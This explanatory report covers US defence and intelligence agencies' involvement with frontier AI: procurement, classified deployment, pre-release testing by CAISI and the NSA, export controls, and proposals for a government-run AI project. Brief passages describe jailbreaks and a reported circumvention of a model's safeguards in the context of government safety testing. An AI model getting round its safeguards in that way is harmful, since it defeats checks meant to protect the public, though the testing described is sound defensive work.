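# Military and intelligence involvement in frontier AI, and the oversight of those who use it

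## The institutions, people and systems involved

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and test the most capable AI systems, fund part of the research behind them, and negotiate with the developers over which uses to allow. Their officers and analysts use the systems to sort intelligence, plan operations and identify possible targets. The United States has the fullest public record, in its contracts, lawsuits and congressional audits, so accounts of the subject focus mostly on American institutions. China, Israel, Britain and France do comparable work but publish less about it.

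### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Common American examples are OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Older military AI typically did one job, such as spotting ships in radar images, whereas a frontier model can summarise an intercepted phone call, write software and draft an operations order.

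Engineers make a frontier AI model by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data. A program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a Senate bill of October 2026 would require large AI contractors to report a theft of weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

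Private companies build these models mainly because they can fund them. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the companies pay for this with sales to ordinary customers and money from investors who expect more sales. A defence laboratory has a single customer, a budget that Congress sets each year, and government pay scales in a field where companies offer researchers very high pay. The state paid for and owned nuclear weapons, which had no civilian market, but the market for software that writes code and answers questions is overwhelmingly civilian, and the Pentagon is one buyer among many. In 2025 it signed contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, for access to models that already existed or that the companies would have built anyway.

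### The American institutions

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. President Donald Trump renamed it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change its legal name. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the new name as "secondary". Pete Hegseth is the department's secretary. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is its chief technology officer and the official AI companies most often face in public disputes. Hegseth placed most of the department's technology bodies under Michael, according to the War Department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. These bodies include DARPA, which funds long-range research, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms, and the department's central AI office.

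Until August 2025 the head of that AI office answered to the deputy secretary of defence, and since then he has answered to Michael. In autumn 2026 the office's name changed from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order marks no technical advance and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in its October 2026 audit *Artificial Intelligence* that the office both leads the department's adoption of AI and oversees whether the department uses it responsibly. These two duties conflict whenever a safety check would delay adoption.

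The armed services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip the forces, and run many AI projects of their own. Officials from the AI office told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

Some intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. The Central Intelligence Agency is separate. The Director of National Intelligence heads all the intelligence agencies, advises the president and oversees the National Intelligence Program, but commands no troops. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, became director in August 2026. Two months later Trump also put him in charge of a new federal task force on AI, as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence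 director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The country's senior intelligence official is therefore also coordinating its civilian AI policy, at least for now.

Among the contractors, a model developer such as OpenAI trains the model, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services supplies the computers, and an integrator connects the model to military data. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the best-known integrator. It built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and Claude was first used on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven tools, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). There can therefore be two contracts between a developer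 and the analyst who uses its model.

### From the president to the operator

Orders to fight run from the president, as commander in chief, to the secretary of defence and then to the head of a combatant command. Some of the eleven commands cover a region, such as the Middle East, and others cover a function, such as cyber operations. The commander passes orders through subordinate headquarters to a unit and then to the operator, who directs an AI system or acts on its output. The operator may be a soldier, an analyst or a civilian. Operators usually work at a screen today, but brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, would give them a more direct way to control the system.

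Several powerful people stand outside this chain of command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president but commands no forces. The service chiefs prepare troops whom others will lead in battle. Michael's office chooses technology and negotiates the terms of its use, but it cannot order a strike. A company engineer answers to an employer and is bound by a contract. The officials who promise a company that its model will stay within certain limits usually cannot command the officer who might breach them.

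Hegseth has proposed a combatant command for autonomous systems, but it has not yet been created. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported the announcement on 30 September and noted that the command would be the military's twelfth. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a combatant command on his own authority and must then notify Congress within 60 days, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. Hegseth's memorandum asks for a path to the new command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners were still setting near-term deadlines at the start of December.

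### Decision support, autonomous weapons and agents

Public argument about military AI often conflates three kinds of system that differ in what happens between the machine's output and its effect on the world. Suppose a lorry that may be carrying missiles is parked at the edge of a town.

A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person makes the formal decision. For example, a system might examine satellite pictures of a town, label a lorry as a probable missile launcher and move it up a list for an officer, who then decides whether to attack. Maven began as a system of this type. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), it detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

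The Pentagon's governing policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A drone sent over a town to destroy launchers fits the definition if it finds a lorry and strikes it unprompted. It fits even if a soldier was watching and could have called it off, because the Pentagon also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) records. Academic writers would describe that soldier as "on the loop" and reserve "in the loop" for a person who must approve an attack before the weapon can carry it out. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* fairly criticises people for using such phrases interchangeably, which obscures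 their meaning.

American policy neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the Department of Defense revised its directive on these weapons in January 2023. An organisation that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The revised directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the department's summary, and the department itself decides what levels are appropriate.

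An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal. It chooses a step (run a search, write and execute some code, send a message), reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished or failed. Its direct effects fall on computer networks. It might, for example, break into a depot's computers and copy a lorry driver's orders or corrupt the maintenance records. Most military agents do more routine work. The War Department announced in May 2026 that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them in five months on GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform. It credited the platform with cutting many tasks from months to days, but did not publish the measurements. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of agents for cyber operations, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an account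 of the GAO audit by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The rules on autonomous weapons are largely unhelpful here because they exempt cyber weapons, according to CSIS.

The same frontier model can be used in all three kinds of system, so selling a model for summarising documents does not necessarily keep it out of targeting. Decision support can also be close to autonomy in practice. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds has formally made the decisions, but the results may differ little from those of an autonomous system.

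### Classified networks

The US government sorts classified information into three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. For cloud computing, the Pentagon uses a separate scale of Impact Levels from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs its networks. Impact Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, below both levels. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Levels 6 and 7, but did not disclose when the models would arrive or how much, if anything, it was paying.

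Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, so a company cannot give the military a login to its public service. Engineers instead install a copy of the model on computers inside the network, where the questions, answers and logs stay. A developer can scan conversations on its public service for signs of misuse, but inside a classified network it must rely on employees with security clearances, who can check only as much as the government permits. Outside researchers can test the public version of a model, but the military version may have different instructions, safeguards and access to data. Journalists cannot use freedom-of-information law to obtain logs that are properly classified, and an employee who leaks them risks prison.

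Secrecy law explains only part of the lack of public information. Vincent found in November 2026 that the AI office, after its renaming, had cut the leadership page of its public website to two names. Pentagon spokespersons also would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, although the Pentagon had announced an appointment to that post in August. The terms of access for companies are also unsettled. In late October Michael ordered a study of up to twelve months on how suppliers get authorisation, accounts and connections on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

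### Three rules for every attack

The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on whom and what a force may attack in war, and how. The same rules apply when the force uses software. States wrote the three basic rules on attacks into the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it accepts the core of these rules as custom that binds every state.

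*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio for this, and commanders are judged on what they could reasonably have known at the time. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that will spare civilians most, warn civilians if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

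Before striking a lorry at the edge of a town, the rule of distinction requires an attacker to determine whether it is a launcher or a farmer's vehicle. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to the family in the next house against the launcher's importance to the battle. Precautions might include a second drone pass, a smaller bomb or waiting until the street is empty. A model may well help to recognise the vehicle or estimate how many people are nearby. Weighing those people against a military gain is different, because there is no agreed set of correct answers on which to train or test a machine. Pentagon policy leaves the duty with people. It requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. A superior may also be held responsible for crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish.

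### From defence laboratories to Project Maven and back

Defence money paid for much of early computing. The US Army financed ENIAC, one of the first electronic general-purpose computers, to calculate artillery tables. From the early 1960s the Pentagon agency now called DARPA funded the first large AI laboratories, at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and later the computer network that grew into the internet. The state was then the field's main funder. Its position weakened in the 2010s, when neural networks running on graphics chips overtook older methods for recognising images and speech, and the companies with the most data and chips took the lead.

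The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 as an attempt to catch up in AI. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the project's software was meant to flag vehicles, buildings and people to show analysts where to look. Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology, and its part became public in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and some resigned. The protest led Google to announce in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Maven continued with other contractors and grew into the platform that Palantir now supplies.

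The large AI companies began returning to defence work in 2024. That January, OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to similar agencies. In December, OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and Pentagon contracts followed in 2025 and 2026.

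The state, which once funded AI research, now rents the field's most important products from a handful of companies and runs them where those companies have little view of how they are used. Is the technology controlled by the company that trains a model, the department that buys it, or the president who commands the department? And who oversees the officer, analyst or contractor who uses it?

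## How defence and intelligence agencies influence AI companies

American defence and intelligence agencies influence frontier developers by buying their models, testing them before release and controlling access to government secrets. These methods depend largely on the companies' consent. The government can also use legal force, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. Lawyers disagree about how much more it could force companies to do under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

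### Purchasing

The Pentagon's AI office signed a frontier-model contract with OpenAI in June 2025 and one each with Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million, but the first commitment can be far smaller. The department set aside about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI, which was to build prototypes for combat and office work. The separate May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover installing models and other AI products on classified networks.

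These sums are small for the sellers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1 per cent of OpenAI's sales. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so the same amount would have added less than 0.06 per cent, which a company of its size can afford to give up.

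In some ways, the Pentagon has more bargaining power than the contract's value suggests. Military work brings security approvals and contacts that help a company sell to other agencies, and it may reassure cautious customers such as banks. Losing the Pentagon's favour can also cost a company more than the contract is worth. When the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the designation also threatened the company's sales to other defence contractors. A department with several suppliers can use the competition between them to get better terms, at least until its staff have built their work around one model.

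The Pentagon has more financial power over integrators. Palantir, for example, would find it much harder than Google to refuse a request from the armed forces. It earned 55 per cent of its 2024 revenue from government customers, and in August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with it worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

### Changes in company policy

OpenAI and Google relaxed their rules before the 2025 contracts. In January 2024, OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses but still told customers not to use its products to develop weapons or harm people. An army could use ChatGPT to plan supply deliveries but not to design a missile. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national-security work that fitted its mission, such as its cybersecurity project with DARPA.

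Google made a broader change in February 2025, when it deleted its whole list of forbidden applications. The list had covered weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued in a joint post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

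The timing suggests but does not prove that companies changed their rules to win defence customers. Other factors may also have contributed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, executives worried about China, and each company could see its rivals making similar changes. Employees had also lost some of the power they had shown over Project Maven in 2018. Google fired about 50 workers in April 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Management could make these changes without anyone else's permission, so a published policy is a weak safeguard against a customer the company wants to keep.

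### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its staff test unreleased models for abilities that would help someone break into computers or make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such tests in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

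Developers may give the government versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A public model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Testers using a version without those refusals can find out how much a criminal could learn from the model by stealing its weights or getting around its safeguards (a jailbreak).

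The centre's partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and evaluations for AI developers, recently produced a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the models were typically right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private because a model trained on the questions could score well without having the underlying skill.

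CAISI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this arrangement will let politics shape the centre's findings, while supporters hope it will bring more attention and money.

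Organisations on both the right and the left doubt the government's capacity. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, criticises Congress for neither authorising CAISI by statute nor funding it properly. It also criticises the federal pay ceiling of around $250,000. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the liberal Brennan Center, criticises the administration for gutting agencies and being open to outside interests.

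An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a formal role in testing AI models. Trump had begun his term by promising to free AI from government constraints. The White House changed its position because of new models that were very good at finding security flaws, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Even so, Trump called off a first signing of the order because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

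The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may happen before public release, although news reports often describe the period as coming before public release. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

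The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. NSA staff who learn of a flaw through a new model may want to exploit it before anyone repairs it. The executive order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and coordinate repairs. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions the choice of the Treasury, because most of the government's cyber expertise is in departments that the Treasury only has to consult.

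Officials finished the testing framework by early August and kept it secret. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even say whether a review took place, CBS News reported, though Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, a source told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Smaller developers fear that the framework will entrench those companies. The secrecy has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

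Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a reasonable case for secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which it would want to keep private anyway. But this justifies hiding the test questions and results more than hiding the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold would at least let developers know whether their models were likely to face review.

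The framework also exempts open-source models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Semafor cites a Politico report that the framework covers only the top products of American developers. A foreign group could therefore download a capable open model that the NSA had never reviewed.

### Clearances and the protection of weights

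A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and the employees who handle secrets need personal clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, oversees the companies and runs background checks on most of the employees. The company must disclose foreign ownership, appoint a security officer, report suspicious contacts and accept inspections. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which seriously restricts an industry that recruits worldwide. The researchers who know a model best may therefore be unable to see how it behaves on a classified network.

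Agencies also help companies protect their model weights. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to share threat information with industry. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute with long ties to the Pentagon, concluded in 2024 that developers would need help from national-security agencies to withstand the most capable foreign spies. Such help also creates personal ties. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in June 2024, and a year later the Army commissioned several technology executives as reserve officers.

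AI companies still find it hard to guard against their own employees. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. The Justice Department has since created an AI task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The task force's main concerns include misuse of AI by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

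Giving the government a copy of a model for testing creates another place it could be stolen from. The June order calls for protection against insiders and hackers during the tests. The NSA has had sensitive software stolen before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and the next year other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

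### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw two commercial models. Anthropic received the directive on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

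The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported the government's claim that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic received the directive even though it had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before release.

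Commerce first let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* called export controls a "blunt tool" in this case. Other agencies had not reviewed the directive, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

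De Mooy argues that companies cooperate with "voluntary" review because they expect resisting to hurt them more. The shutdown makes that plausible, since it showed every developer that the government could interrupt their sales within hours. But the directive came from a civilian department, so it is weaker evidence of the Pentagon's or the NSA's own power. Export controls also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded, and they can only block access, not make a company do something for the government.

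The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the government influence over AI companies. It allows the government to give priority ratings to orders it considers necessary for national defence, which suppliers must generally accept and fill before other customers' orders. The Act also lets the government offer loans and purchase commitments, and demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used the power to demand information in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

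The Pentagon could probably use a priority rating under the Defense Production Act to get priority access to a service that a developer already sells. If computing capacity ran short, for example, the company might have to serve the armed forces before its commercial customers. It is less clear whether the Pentagon could use the Act to make a developer retrain a model to remove its refusals. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, during their dispute over permitted uses.

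Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. A developer would argue that it has never sold a version without safeguards and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. Government lawyers would reply that the military wants the same model with different settings, and that the statute gives the president more power than the regulations do. They could also expect judges to be reluctant to overrule the president on national defence.

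The developer might also claim that the government was compelling speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring the company to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI then got into the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling on the argument.

The Act does not let the president seize a company or its weights, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. It also does not prevent employees from resigning. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but a court could also order the developer to comply. The Act therefore looks more useful for obtaining an existing product than for making unwilling engineers build a new one.

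### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, on 4 October 2026. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Trump also named to it Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, and will report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press.

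The group's first job is the 120-day report, an assignment the Wall Street Journal first revealed, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Trump's announcement mentioned no power to license models or give orders to companies, so the group's influence will depend on whether he and the agencies act on its advice.

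As an intelligence chief, Clayton has some advantages in this job. He can read secret reports on foreign AI programmes and on attempts to steal American weights, and he already coordinates agencies that rarely share information willingly. He also has enforcement experience that most intelligence officials lack. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he was chairman, and he later handled espionage cases as a federal prosecutor in New York, according to Financial Express.

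The case for Clayton is strong on espionage and foreign competition but much weaker on the rest of the task force's assignment. He has never been an AI researcher or run a technology company, and much of the assignment lies outside intelligence work. Consumer protection and public trust call for open argument, whereas intelligence agencies work in secret by habit and often by law. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he may put more weight on speed than on caution. Michael's membership also raises a concern, because he would be advising on the government's role in an industry that his own department buys from.

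The task force had published little by early November. A Justice Department memorandum dated 13 October made the department's own new task force the main point of contact with Clayton's group. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a separate report on AI's risks.

### China, Britain and France

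China's government has more direct power over its companies than the American government has. In the 2010s, Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy. The policy is to share technology, staff and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy, and in 2017 Xi became head of a commission to direct it. The National Intelligence Law, passed the same year, requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. China also requires developers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, whereas the American review is formally voluntary.

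This does not mean every Chinese AI company works for the army. The People's Liberation Army still publishes tenders and buys from suppliers, many of them state-owned defence groups. Private firms face slow procurement and security licensing, and military work can bring American sanctions that cut them off from chips and foreign customers. Chinese developers also release many of their best models with open weights, which the army can download without their help, as it can American open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama.

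Britain relies more on expertise and access. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with American companies and works with the country's intelligence agencies. Its larger budget helps it hire people whom the developers take seriously. But Britain has little power to compel a company based in California, and even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to Alphabet. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the sale of a sensitive British AI company, but it became law seven years after Google bought DeepMind.

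France has its own frontier developer, Mistral AI, although its models have generally trailed the best American ones. The armed forces ministry created a defence AI agency in 2024 and announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. The ministry and its research bodies can run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This protects France if a foreign government cuts off access, as the US government did to every foreign user of Fable in June 2026. It also leaves the ministry dependent on one domestic company, which must raise enough private money to keep up with much larger rivals.

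## Proposals for a government-run AI project

Since 2024 several writers and a commission that advises Congress have called on the American government to take charge of frontier AI instead of paying companies for access to finished models. Supporters often call the idea a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Plans with this name differ greatly in how much control they would give the government.

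### Degrees of state control

A government that wants more influence can start by giving companies or researchers money for chips and electricity, though they still decide what to train. If the government owns the data centres, it can also choose who uses them and guard them against spies, but it still needs somebody to supply a model.

Buying shares brings a government part of the profits and, if the stake is large enough, real voting power. The United States took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further and proposed 50 per cent stakes in the big AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares and give citizens a say in the technology's future, as Dolan explains in *Automatic for the people?*

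Officials could also work inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Inspectors with similar access to an AI developer could check its security and read its test results as they came in. If Congress also let them veto a training run, the government would share control of the company without owning it.

A merger would pool the researchers, chips and trade secrets of rival developers in one organisation. Competition law would normally prevent this, although the Defense Production Act gives companies some protection when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. Under full nationalisation, the state would own the model weights and employ the staff. A president would almost certainly need Congress to authorise this. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on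 his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. This definition is too broad, because a small non-voting stake would not let officials decide what a developer trains or releases. The Commerce Department owned no shares in Anthropic when it got two of the company's models withdrawn in June 2026.

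### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within a few years, and believes it will decide wars. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would leave such a technology to a start-up.

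Aschenbrenner's first reason, which he thinks would be enough on its own, is the risk of theft. He doubts that any private company could keep its weights from China's intelligence services if those services made the weights their main target. He wants the government to vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure facilities and physically protect the data centres.

He also wants elected governments to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He compares a chief executive in control of superintelligence to Elon Musk in control of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governing arrangements of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. A national project would also help the United States stay ahead of China. With a secure lead, its managers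 could delay a training run for three months if safety tests gave worrying results. Competing companies would find that harder, because a rival might use the time to overtake them.

Aschenbrenner imagines a project closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to an army takeover of the laboratories. It might be a joint venture that developers join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide the money, and the Senate might confirm the project's leaders. Companies would sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. He presents this mainly as a prediction, and says he is not confident the government would run the project well.

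He expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The NSA's role in testing and the June export directive have since moved the government some way in that direction. But the leading developers have not merged, and Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November 2026, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). His forecast can't be judged wrong until the end of 2028.

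The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

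Despite the name, the commission proposed paying private companies to go faster rather than asking the government to run a laboratory. It offered little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that stood to gain from more military spending on AI.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to run such a project, makes the starkest version of the security argument, claiming that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. It also warns that a national project would be hard to secure. The public record includes individual cases, such as Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, but does not establish that every developer has been penetrated.

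The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help with security, but a weaker reason for it to manage AI development. Private contractors already hold secret designs for aircraft and submarines under rules that the Pentagon enforces, and similar rules could cover model weights. Government command would require more than security rules, because someone in government would need the legal power to decide when a company may train or release a system.

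Some on the left want public ownership for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives are at stake and that oligarchs should not control the technology. His aims could easily conflict with Aschenbrenner's, because a secret military project might keep model weights away from China while giving the public even less say than it has now.

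### Sabotage, secrecy and concentrated power

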